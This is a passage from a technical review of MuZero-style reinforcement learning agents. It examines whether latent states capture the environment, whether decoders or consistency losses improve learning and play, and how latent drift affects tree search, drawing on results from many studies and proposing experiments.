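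The networks could represent the hidden state when Allchin trained them on the correct answers. When they learned from reward, a linear probe failed to recover the state adequately for 86 of 103 *permutation automata*, machines in which no symbol sends two states to the same next state. It also failed for 20 of 50 other machines. Allchin suggests that random symbols obscure the effect of earlier choices. In the counting task, one later random symbol makes odd and even totals equally likely whatever the agent did before, so the reward gives little guidance about the earlier action.

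These agents were model-free, so their failure rates don't carry over to MuZero, but the relationship between their performance and what they learned may be more relevant. The agents failed to learn the state of 106 machines, and they earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward on only two of those. An agent that played well had therefore usually learned the hidden state. By analogy, MuZero's strong play suggests that its encoded states contain much of what it needs to choose a move. It is weaker evidence about information that the reward never depends on, or about states unrolled several steps ahead.

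### What is still missing from the evidence

More recent probing studies have mostly examined agents with some form of grounding, and none of the five models described here learned from MuZero's three targets alone. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found object positions and scores in the internal states of IRIS and DIAMOND, two models trained to simulate Breakout and Pong. Shifting these states along the directions the probes found also changed the models' predictions, which suggests the models use this information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. Their probes usually recovered positions easily, with errors 0–7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For velocities the figure was 3–22%, so grounding does not guarantee a complete copy of the environment either.

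For such agents, the evidence differs between the three gaps. Encoded states can keep more information than the loss requires, but the Chaser result suggests that unrolled states may lose details the agent needs. There is little sign that the code becomes readable on its own, since researchers could interpret even the four-number MountainCar code only by comparing it with the true state. The evidence for drift is strongest, because de Vries and colleagues observed it directly and repeatedly in a simple deterministic environment.

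A better test would start with a fully trained MuZero agent in a deterministic game whose true state is available from the simulator. After freezing the agent, researchers could train one decoder on encoded states and another on states unrolled by five steps. Each would predict both relevant facts, such as the ball's position, and irrelevant ones, such as the digits of the score. Comparing the decoders on new games would help to separate lost information from drift:

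| Encoded-state decoder, tested on unrolled states | Decoder trained on unrolled states | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the information survives in a shared code |
| fails | succeeds | the information survives in a different code |
| fails | fails | the information is lost, or the decoder is too weak |

Repeating the test with more powerful decoders, and with an untrained agent as a baseline, would make the last result easier to interpret. Researchers could then alter the ball's position in the latent state, as Zhang did with the simulators, and check whether MuZero's policy and value change as they would if the ball were really there.

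## Does grounding improve learning and play?

MuZero, whose latent states are unconstrained, matched or beat AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, so an agent does not need grounding to play well. Grounding might still help it learn faster, finish stronger or cope better with unfamiliar situations. A study that measures only one of these effects can miss the others. So far, the evidence for faster learning is much better than the evidence for stronger final play.

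### Plentiful experience or frequent rewards

Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero with and without a decoder in five environments. The agent sees images in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid are simulated bodies that the agent observes as a list of numbers. After long training, the final scores were nearly the same with and without the decoder, but rapid learning began sooner with it in every environment except Humanoid.

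The final scores are similar partly because ordinary MuZero already solved 97% of the Sokoban puzzles, which left little room for a decoder to improve the results there.

The one large difference was on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum and rewards are rare. Hamrick and colleagues also trained versions of MuZero that used search for fewer purposes. One version used search only to compute its training targets and took its actions during training directly from the policy prior. Without a decoder, this version did no better on Acrobot than an untrained policy, but with a decoder it earned reward. The researchers think the model learned without a decoder was so poor that its errors built up when the agent looked ahead to work out which actions deserved credit.

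MuZero had more room to improve in the CartPole experiments by de Vries and colleagues, where it solved the task in only about 75% of training runs. A run counted as solved if MuZero consistently earned the maximum reward of 500 over ten test episodes. Neither a decoder nor a consistency loss reliably raised the share of solved runs. The researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each loss, and performance dipped at 0.1. They suspect that reward alone soon gives the latent states a useful structure, because CartPole gives a reward at every step.

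Guei and colleagues compared MuZero with and without a decoder in five games. For the two board games, they used Elo ratings, in which a lead of 89 points means winning about five games in eight. They set the agent without a decoder at 1000 and estimated the other agent's rating from 200 games between the two. For the three Atari games, they averaged the scores of the last 100 training games.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
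|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9 board) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The decoder seems to help in three games and to hurt slightly in the other two, but these differences may be due to chance. A second experiment shows how much the scores can vary. Guei and colleagues trained agents with four decoder weights in each game (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 in Go, and 1, 15, 25 and 35 in Breakout), each with and without a consistency loss. Scholz and colleagues had earlier explored combinations of reconstruction and consistency losses to improve performance.

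| | Lowest weight | Second | Third | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, decoder only | 1131 | 919 | 1089 | 947 |
| Go, decoder and consistency | 965 | 1035 | 977 | 1040 |
| Breakout, decoder only | 351 | 351 | 331 | 367 |
| Breakout, decoder and consistency | 384 | 382 | 359 | 359 |

In Go without a consistency loss, raising the decoder weight from 0.5 to 1 added 170 points, and raising it to 2 lost 141. These swings more likely come from variation between training runs than from the weight itself. If two agents trained with identical settings can also end up 100 points apart, the decoder's 89-point lead could easily be luck.

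The pattern is slightly clearer in Breakout, where the consistency loss raised the score by about 30 points at each of the three lower weights and reduced it by 8 at the highest. The average rose from 350 to 371, or 6%. Guei and colleagues see no clear trend in either game, and four pairs of agents are too few to establish one.

### Rare rewards or little experience

De Vries and colleagues got a different result in MountainCar, where rewards are sparse. Over ten repetitions, MuZero learned faster with either loss than with neither, and fastest with the consistency loss. All versions eventually performed equally well. Since they used the same kind of small network and the same two losses as in CartPole, the contrast supports their view that grounding helps most when reward gives little guidance, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

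The largest reported effect comes from *Atari 100k*, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. This amounts to about two hours of play, or 400,000 frames per game, against 20 billion for the original MuZero. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human tester:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

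EfficientZero made three additions to MuZero. Besides the consistency loss, it predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately, and it corrects value targets that come from outdated policies. Its developers removed each addition in turn:

| Version of EfficientZero | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
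| Without predicting summed rewards | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without correcting old value targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |

Removing the consistency loss cut the agent's mean score by 55% and its median score by 69%, which put both below the human level. The complete agent, published in 2021, was the first to exceed the human level on both measures with two hours of play.

Three games, Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing, account for half of the fall in the mean. In Breakout, for example, the human tester scored only 29 points more than random play, so every further 29 points adds 1 to the normalised score. But the agent scored higher with the consistency loss in 21 of the 26 games, lower in four and the same in one.

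The agent used the consistency loss together with image augmentation (small random shifts and changes in brightness), so the augmentation might have caused the improvement. In tests on eight games, agents without augmentation did about as well overall as the complete agent, while those without the consistency loss did much worse, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

The individual scores are uncertain because each game had only three training runs. In Asterix, the complete agent's scores ranged from 15,031 to 43,220 across runs. Even the lowest is about seven times the agent's average of 2,066 without the consistency loss.

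Two results from Breakout suggest that the agent without the loss may have been learning slowly rather than failing to learn. It scored 12 in an experiment with 100,000 training steps and 237 in another with 120,000. The extra 20,000 steps trained only on stored games. The complete agent scored 389 and 414 in the same two experiments. These were separate runs, and the learning rate also dropped after step 100,000, so extra training may not explain the whole difference.

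Grounding seems to help with rare rewards and with limited experience, even when only one of them is a problem. Q*bert gives rewards often, but EfficientZero's score on it fell from 13,782 to 5,341 without the consistency loss. In MountainCar, the agents trained until every version had mastered the task, and grounding still made them faster.

Breakout also allows a rough comparison between short and long training. Removing the consistency loss lowered EfficientZero's score by 43%. In the experiments by Guei and colleagues, whose agents could store a million frames, the same change lowered the score by about 6%. The agents differ in too many other ways for an exact comparison, but a smaller drop with longer training is what we would expect if the loss makes up for a lack of experience.

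### Images, short lists of numbers and boards

How much a consistency loss helps also seems to depend on what the agent observes. *LightZero* (Niu, Pu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark and code library for MuZero-style agents, compares MuZero trained with and without the loss in three environments. In Pong, where the agent observes images, removing the loss significantly reduced performance. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft and observes a short list of numbers, the loss helped only slightly. In tic-tac-toe it was not important, and with a different training algorithm it slowed early learning.

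They also used cosine similarity to measure how closely the predicted and encoded states agreed. The similarity rose in Pong from 0.875 at the start of training to 0.987 after 800,000 steps, but fell in tic-tac-toe from 0.782 to 0.662.

Niu and colleagues point out that consecutive tic-tac-toe boards differ in only one square, and suggest that the loss may therefore interfere with the rest of the training. This can't be the whole explanation, because consecutive Pong screens are also nearly identical. A more important reason may be that a single mark can turn a drawn position into a lost one, so the encoder has to give very similar boards very different latent states.

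There is too little evidence to conclude that consistency losses are bad for board games. The slowdown occurred in one tiny game with one training algorithm. In the Go experiments by Guei and colleagues, adding the loss lowered the rating at two decoder weights and raised it at the other two.

The evidence that the consistency loss helps is broader for image observations. Niu and colleagues found that it improved MuZero in five of six Atari games and made little difference in the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man. EfficientZero's gain in Ms. Pac-Man was also modest, from 1,090 to 1,281. The loss may help more with images because the encoder has to learn to find objects such as the ball and the paddle, while an agent in LunarLander receives its position and speed directly. But the type of observation is not the only factor, since the loss also sped up learning in MountainCar, where the agent observes just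 two numbers.

### New levels and new tasks

Most of these studies test agents in the same game they trained on. Anand and colleagues instead trained MuZero on 500 levels of each ProcGen game and tested it on unseen levels. They added three kinds of grounding, one at a time: a decoder, a self-predictive loss (a form of consistency loss), and a contrastive loss (which adds negative examples). They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action directly and does not plan. Scores range from 0 to 1, the highest possible.

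| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with a decoder | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The self-predictive loss added 0.14, as much as moving from Q-learning to MuZero did. These agents trained on 30 million frames per game, 75 times the two hours of play allowed in Atari 100k, so grounding can help well beyond the first two hours. The agent with the contrastive loss also needed less experience, matching ordinary MuZero's final score after only 10 million frames.

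When Anand and colleagues compared agents that did equally well on the training levels, those with grounding generally did better on the new levels, so faster learning doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The decoder helped least, even with an added penalty for the worst pixel in each image. The penalty was meant to fix a known weakness, which is that a decoder can do well by drawing only the easy parts. This ranking fits the argument that reconstruction makes a model learn irrelevant detail, but each score is the median of only three to five runs.

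Grounding also helped more when the training levels were more varied. It barely improved performance on new levels after training on only 10, but helped a great deal with 100 or more. This is the opposite of what one might expect if grounding simply made up for a lack of data. Presumably, a more detailed model of ten levels still gives little information about new ones.

Unlike a new level, a new task changes what earns reward, so reconstruction ought to be most useful there, as with the corridor's lamp. Anand and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing an object or picking it up. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and measured the agents' success rate on new ones, immediately and after up to 10 million steps of practice.

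| Test on new tasks | MuZero | MuZero with a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 training tasks, no practice | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| After 10 training tasks, with practice | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| After 45 training tasks, no practice | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| After 45 training tasks, with practice | 76.7% | 81.7% |

The decoder made almost no difference without practice, but with practice, success rates were 3 to 5 percentage points higher for agents that had it. Anand and colleagues nevertheless report no additional benefit, based on cumulative regret, which adds up the agent's shortfall over the whole practice period. Both results could hold if agents with a decoder started more slowly and finished higher, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

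This result is disappointing for reconstruction, but the decoder may still have preserved useful information. An agent whose latent state includes the lamp must still discover that the reward now depends on it. Anand and colleagues suggest that this exploration may be the main obstacle. They also note that the model learned from data collected for the training tasks, so it may be inaccurate in situations that arise only in the new tasks.

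### Grounding without a decoder

Even if grounding helps, the agent may not need to reconstruct pixels. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, removed the decoder from DreamerV3 and trained the model's memory to predict the features that the image encoder would extract from the next observation. They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which earlier Dreamers without decoders had done badly. These included MuDreamer, which learns partly by predicting the agent's actions, and DreamerPro, which compares altered copies of the same image.

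| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% | not reported |

Hauri and Zenke conclude that their agent, Dreamer-CDP, matches DreamerV3, but whether it does depends on the measure. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Raising the success rate for one achievement from 0% to 1% of episodes increases the score more than raising another from 90% to 100%. Dreamer-CDP's lead on this score could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and its total reward was lower than DreamerV3's. Hauri and Zenke took the DreamerV3 figures from earlier publications instead of running the two agents side by side.

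The tests in which Hauri and Zenke removed parts of their own agent are more informative:

| Version of Dreamer-CDP | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 16.2% |
| Reward loss does not shape the latent states | 12.7% |
| Without Dreamer's two divergence terms | 6.3% |
| Without predicting the next features | 3.2% |

The last version had no decoder and no feature prediction, but it still learned to predict rewards and trained its predicted discrete codes to match the encoded ones. These signals were not enough on Crafter. Predicting the features of the next image made a much larger difference than letting the reward loss shape the latent states. This agrees with the earlier finding that DreamerV3 relied more on reconstruction than on reward and value prediction. It suggests that the useful signal comes from the observations but does not have to be pixels.

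Arguably, this does not test MuZero's approach, because value and policy losses also shape MuZero's latent states, while Dreamer trains its actor and critic separately from its world model. A fair test would add those losses to Dreamer's world model before removing the grounding.

Morihira and colleagues tested R2-Dreamer, their version without a decoder, more widely, on 20 tasks with simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite and 50 tasks from Meta-World. They trained a separate agent for each task and repeated the training five times. On average, R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 and with TD-MPC2, which also has no decoder. It clearly outperformed DreamerV3 only in the tests with shrunken objects. On ordinary tasks, its main advantage was speed.

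Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, and better when natural video played in the background. But it reached only half of DreamerV3's score on Crafter. Hauri and Zenke think this is because the agent's actions provide a relatively weak training signal in Crafter.

### Do policies need a decoder more than planners do?

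Some recent agents keep a decoder even though they also match predicted states to encoded ones. The robot world model by Tang and colleagues is one of them. Otherwise it learns in much the same way as LeWorldModel, and the robot's policy then learns from imagined experience. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of training the model's latent predictions, on a set of long robot tasks called LIBERO Long:

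| Training of the latent predictions | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, from real encoded states | 61.4% |
| Repeatedly from the model's own predictions, scoring only the last in each window | 68.0% |
| Repeatedly from the model's own predictions, scoring all of them | 71.2% |

Tang and colleagues gave all three models the same decoder, including the one in the first row, which imitates LeWorldModel even though LeWorldModel has no decoder. The improvement of almost 10 percentage points over the first row therefore comes from how they trained the predictions, not from the decoder. A Dreamer-style model, which also reconstructs images, reached 69.6% on the same tasks.

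A decoder might still be more useful for learning a policy than for planning. A tree search uses only the model's predictions, but a policy trained in imagination chooses actions from the latent state itself, so it might benefit from more visual detail.

The available evidence gives this idea little support. Hamrick and colleagues tried their decoder in agents that searched only during training and in agents that also searched during testing. The decoder had little effect on the final performance of either kind, apart from the Acrobot case. Dreamer-CDP and R2-Dreamer learn their policies in imagination and do well without a decoder.

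Neither comparison is decisive. Hamrick and colleagues always trained the policy on targets from search, so none of their agents learned a policy in imagination, as Dreamer does. A direct test would be to train the same world model with and without a decoder, then use each version both for tree search and for training a policy in imagination.

### What would settle the question

These studies are difficult to combine because they differ in their agents, games, amounts of experience and kinds of grounding. A decisive experiment would train one implementation of MuZero with a decoder, with a consistency loss, with both and with neither, using several amounts of experience for each version. Researchers could separate the effect of rare rewards from that of the game itself by delaying all the points until the end of an episode. They could also present the same game either as images or as a list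 of object positions.

Each version would need many more training runs than most of these studies used. The eight Go ratings in the experiment with different weights have a standard deviation of about 73 points. If that spread is mostly chance, an experiment would need about a dozen agents per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 89 points.

This is feasible at the scale of Atari 100k. Niu and colleagues report that their code trains an Atari agent for 100,000 steps in about four hours on one A100 graphics processor. Running each of four versions 12 times on each of 26 games would take about 5,000 processor-hours. If training time grows in proportion to experience, training one agent on 30 million frames would take about 300 hours, so the longer runs would have to cover only a few games.

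The learning curves would matter more than any single score. If the four versions' scores converge as experience grows, as they did in MountainCar, grounding mainly reduces how much experience the agent needs. If a gap remains after very long training in the same game, unconstrained latent states limit how well the agent can play. If the gap disappears on familiar levels but remains on new ones, the main benefit of grounding is generalisation, as the ProcGen results suggest.

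## Can an agent plan well when its latent states drift?

Every latent state below the root of a MuZero search tree is an unrolled state. If drift makes the predictions from those states wrong, the search compares actions using wrong numbers. If drift leaves the predictions unchanged, as with the gap between the corridor codes 4 and 104, the search chooses the same moves it would without drift.

Jinke He and colleagues tested how accurate MuZero's predictions are and how much the agent gains by planning with them. They trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a deterministic version of LunarLander, and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages of training.

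### Errors along familiar and unfamiliar paths

Their measure takes a sequence of *h* actions and compares the discounted rewards it really earns with those the model predicts:

$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r^{k}\,\right|$$

Here *u* is the real reward and *r* is the predicted reward. The measure doesn't use the value network, so it isolates the model. It is also unaffected by harmless drift, because it evaluates only predictions.

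For the actions MuZero would choose, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. The longest horizons were 10 steps in CartPole and LunarLander and 5 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the model equally far, so the errors do not come from exceeding the training depth.

The prediction error was larger for action sequences that MuZero was less likely to follow, in all three games and at every stage of training that He and colleagues examined. They tried all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in CartPole and every sequence of four in the other two games, then ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to follow them.

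They also used each saved model to evaluate the policies that the same agent had at other stages. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In CartPole and LunarLander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model's estimate of that policy's reward is wrong. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

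### Searching without the policy prior

He et al. then ran the tree search with either the policy prior or a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising. They replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model to make the result depend as much as possible on the model. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the real simulator.

| Search with the learned model | CartPole | LunarLander | Breakout |
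|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | works to some degree | fails | fails |
| Policy prior | beats the prior alone | beats the prior alone | does not beat the prior alone |

Even where search with the learned model beat the policy prior, it improved on it much less than search with the simulator did.

In CartPole and LunarLander, removing the policy prior hurt search with the learned model more than search with the simulator, which suggests errors in the model. Breakout did not show this difference, so the failure there is weaker evidence of model errors. Random rollouts may instead be a poor way to judge a Breakout position.

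He and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. The prior is trained to imitate the agent's past choices, which also produced the model's training data, so the actions it makes most likely are the ones most common in that data. They checked this in CartPole early in training and found smaller prediction errors along the paths the search explored with the policy prior than along those it explored with the uniform prior.

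The prior also guards against other errors. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance dropped drastically, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible moves and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the prior without any search. Because the simulator makes no mistakes, the errors must come from the value network, which was presumably inaccurate in positions the agent seldom reaches.

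He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a more powerful network for computing policies and values, rather than by finding new plans. Search still helps the complete agent, since MuZero with its value network restored did substantially better with search than with its policy prior alone throughout training in all three environments.

### When the errors stop growing

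Guei and colleagues ask why MuZero plays so well if its model is this unreliable. They examined agents trained on Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. All five were trained with a decoder, and the three Atari agents also had a consistency loss, so the results apply to agents whose latent states were tied to observations during training.

They took 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. At each step of a game, they compared the encoded state with one unrolled from five steps earlier and one unrolled from the start of the game. They made the same comparison for the predicted policies and values, and checked the decoded images and predicted rewards against the real ones.

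The errors generally grew as the model unrolled further, but they grew less in the board games than in Atari. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded game stayed close to the real one even when the model unrolled it from the first move. In the Atari games, it stayed close for five steps, the depth used in training, but not for whole games. Errors were also larger in the games from early in training, which contain positions that the finished agent rarely meets. In Pong, the reward and value errors spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted points slightly too early or too late.

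After about 100 steps in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the errors levelled off. A theorem in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives one possible reason. Let *L* be the largest factor by which one application of the dynamics function can multiply the distance between two latent states. Each step multiplies the old error by at most *L* and adds a new error of at most ε, so after *k* steps the total is at most

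$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| *L* | Limit after 5 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 116 |

If *L* is below 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − *L*), which is 1 when *L* is 0.9. But Guei and colleagues did not measure *L*, and a flat error curve doesn't show that the model is still tracking the game. The error could also level off because the predictions have become useless and can't get much worse. For example, if the true values are 1 and 3 equally often and the network always predicts 2, the squared error is 1 after both 100 and 1,000 steps.

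The results in Gomoku are more reassuring. MuZero's searches run past the end of a game more often when the tree is large and few legal moves remain. Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 games to their final position and then 100 steps further. The predicted values still matched the result for about 10 steps after the end, twice the number of steps unrolled in training. But this prediction is unusually easy, because MuZero is already trained to give finished games a constant value.

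### Do the errors cancel out?

A tree search judges each action by an average of many values, and Guei and colleagues argue that this averaging removes much of the error. They write each value as the true one plus an error, so that after *n* visits the average for an action is

$$\bar X = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

They assume that the individual errors δ tend to grow with depth, but that their average tends to shrink as the search collects more values. If the average error goes to zero, the usual guarantee for tree search still applies, and the search settles on the best action.

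Suppose action A has a true value of 0.6 and action B a true value of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a search that visits each action once ranks them in the wrong order 36% of the time. With 100 visits to each, this happens in about one in 5,000 searches.

Systematic errors don't shrink in this way:

| Systematic error | Average for A | Average for B | Better-looking action |
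|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| +0.2 for both | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |
| +0.2 for B only | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

Both kinds of bias violate the assumption that the average error shrinks, but only the bias towards B changes the decision, so the assumption is stricter than necessary. The search will still prefer A as long as B's average error exceeds A's by less than 0.1. If the difference is larger, further simulations make the search more likely to choose B, which is the wrong answer.

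To test the averaging, Guei and colleagues took runs of 1, 15 and 30 consecutive positions from recorded games. For each run, they compared the average value predicted from the encoded states with the average predicted from the unrolled states. In the board games, 15 positions match the typical depth of a search with 400 simulations, and 30 match that of a search with more than 10,000.

In Go, the longer runs had much smaller errors than single positions, as the assumption requires. In Gomoku, the errors settled at around 0.2 instead of disappearing. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the model consistently errs in one direction. The Pong agent still played almost perfectly, perhaps because the bias is the same for every action or because the game is so easy that the bias doesn't matter.

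This test can't distinguish a shared bias from one that favours B, because it uses only the moves the players made and never compares two actions from the same position. The findings of He and colleagues give reason to worry about this comparison, because if predictions are worse for unlikely actions, the errors for a favoured action and a neglected one probably differ. They reported the size of the errors but not their direction, so it is unclear how often a neglected action looks too good. The test also uses the network's own values for encoded states as the standard, so it misses any mistake that the encoded and unrolled values share.

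### What happens in larger searches

Larger searches put the averaging argument to a practical test. They collect more values, but they also reach deeper states and less likely actions.

| Agent | Simulations per move in training | Effect of a much larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues, Go | 800 | keeps improving |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues, 57 Atari games | 50 | improves up to about 100, then flat or slightly worse |
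| Guei and colleagues, Go and Gomoku | 16 | keeps improving |
| Guei and colleagues, Pong | 18 | no change |
| Guei and colleagues, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man | 18 | worse after thousands of simulations |
| Hamrick and colleagues, seven environments | 10 to 50 | median score 4.7 percentage points lower at 625 |

Schrittwieser and colleagues' Go result is the best evidence that an agent can plan well without grounding. They gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. Any drift in MuZero's latent states did not noticeably weaken the search. In Atari, extra search helped little, and they suggest this is because the model was less accurate.

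In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, a very large search made the agents play worse even though they had both a decoder and a consistency loss. Grounding therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will support deep planning.

The policy prior may explain why the damage appears only in large searches. Take the case where B looks like 0.7 and A like 0.6, and suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.98 and B 0.02. Treat the values as already rescaled, and count an untried action's value as 0, as MuZero does. The selection rule then spreads its visits roughly as follows:

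| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Most visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | A |
| 800 | 640 | 160 | A |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | B |

With 50 simulations, the search never tries B, so B's inflated value does no harm. With 5,000, the prior has too little weight to keep the search from trying B. A large search can also help the agent by finding a good action with a low prior probability. Which outcome is more common depends on how accurate the model is for unlikely actions.

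Only part of the decline comes from the model. Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents in mazes not seen during training. With the learned model, more search raised the score slightly up to 125 simulations, then lowered it sharply. With the real simulator, the score did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. Errors in the model thus seem to cause the earlier drop, while errors in the value network and the prior eventually lower the score even when the dynamics are perfect.

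Agents can also avoid much of the problem by planning only a few steps ahead, which gives drift little chance to build up. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the resulting policies were about as good as those trained with deep trees in most environments, and still reasonable in Sokoban and Go.

### Playing blindfolded

In normal play, MuZero encodes a new observation before every move, which discards the drift from the previous search. De Vries and colleagues removed this safeguard in MountainCar by "blindfolding" agents, which received an observation only once every n steps and planned from their own unrolled state in between.

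Every version, including ordinary MuZero with no grounding, still solved the task when it observed the car once every 10 steps, even though training had unrolled the model for only three. Ordinary MuZero's encoded and unrolled paths visibly separate in this environment, so the result suggests that much of its drift is harmless, at least over 10 steps.

As the gaps between observations grew, performance fell for every version except the one with a consistency loss and a latent state of four numbers. That version still solved the task with gaps of up to 200 steps. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the agent could plan a whole episode from its first observation of the car.

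This is the most direct evidence that a consistency loss can make long unrolling more reliable, but it comes from a single repetition. An agent with the same loss and a latent state of eight numbers did not succeed, and de Vries and colleagues note that their results varied strongly between training runs. MountainCar is also an easy test because its physics has no randomness, nothing else moves, and the car mostly has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. In Breakout, a blindfolded agent would have to keep track of the ball, and a small error could make it miss.

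### Actions that the agent never took

Both kinds of grounding take their targets from stored games. A consistency loss can compare a predicted state with an encoded one only if the agent took the action and recorded what followed. It can improve predictions for untried actions only if what the network learns from recorded actions generalizes to them. So there is no strong reason to expect grounding to remove the errors that He and colleagues found for unlikely actions.

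Such errors can persist in TD-MPC2, although it trains with a consistency loss. It plans by sampling many action sequences and, like MuZero, uses a learned value function to estimate the return after the last planned step. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's predicted values with the returns its policy network earned. The predictions were too high by 15% in a simple hopping task, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% in two humanoid robot tasks.

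One possible explanation for inflated value estimates is a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner chooses the actions during training, but the value function is meant to estimate the return from following the policy network. When the policy network would choose an action that the planner never takes, the agent collects no data that could correct an overestimate of that action's value.

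In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) ran a test similar to He and colleagues' test of later policies. They used TD-MPC2 to predict the values of a much stronger agent's policy on a task where a simulated dog must run. A version trained without its planner predicted nearly the same value for every episode, far below the true returns. A version trained with the planner also predicted values that were too low, but by much less. Spieler and Behnke attribute the improvement to the planner's better exploration. Both versions used the same consistency loss, so the difference came from the data.

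These two studies measure the value function, not the drift of unrolled states. They show that grounding is not enough to make values reliable for unfamiliar actions, but they can't show whether grounding helps, because neither includes a TD-MPC2 agent without the consistency loss.

Errors can also compound along familiar actions if a model trains on encoded states but plans from its own predictions, as UniZero's does. *CARE-WM* (2026) finds the same mismatch in LeWorldModel and proposes a training change that improved planning on five control tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding errors, including compact latent states and regular correction from new observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

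### When a decoder makes training unstable

Grounding can also cause problems. Guei and colleagues needed a large decoder weight to get recognisable images from their Atari agents, but with large weights the decoder loss occasionally spiked during training. These spikes seriously harmed both the images and the agents' play.

The decoder loss also trains the encoder and the dynamics function. If the decoder loss has a weight of 25, an increase of 0.1 in it adds 2.5 to the total loss, and the resulting update can overwrite what the agent has learned about rewards and values.

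Their remedy was *gradient clipping*, which limits how much a single training step can change the network. They kept each entry of the decoder's gradient between −0.001 and 0.001, and chose a weight of 25 as a compromise between clear images and stable training. They report the spikes as a practical observation and don't compare runs with and without clipping, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is in general. Ordinary MuZero is not especially stable either; de Vries and colleagues found it sensitive to its settings and random starting parameters even on small tasks.

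### The missing comparison

He et al. suggest repeating their tests on agents trained with reconstruction and consistency losses, which they expect to help most when data is scarce. Nobody seems to have published that comparison yet.

Another experiment could use the same four versions of MuZero as the proposed one on learning and play. Researchers could measure each version's errors for likely and unlikely actions, and run its search with and without the policy prior. Recording the sign of each error would show whether the model tends to overestimate the value of unlikely actions, which averaging can't correct.

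Experiments should also measure drift itself, since a model could drift a lot and still predict accurately, or drift little and predict poorly. A simple test would be to rank the available actions in many positions, once with the model and once with the real simulator, and count how often the top-ranked action differs. If drift predicts those differences, reducing it should improve planning. Otherwise, a consistency loss probably helps for another reason, such as giving the encoder more to learn from.

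## Do decodable latent states make planning transparent?

A decoder may be worth adding to MuZero even if it doesn't improve the agent's play. It can turn every latent state in a search tree into an image, which might let a person see which states the agent evaluated before it moved.

### Recoverable, faithful and used

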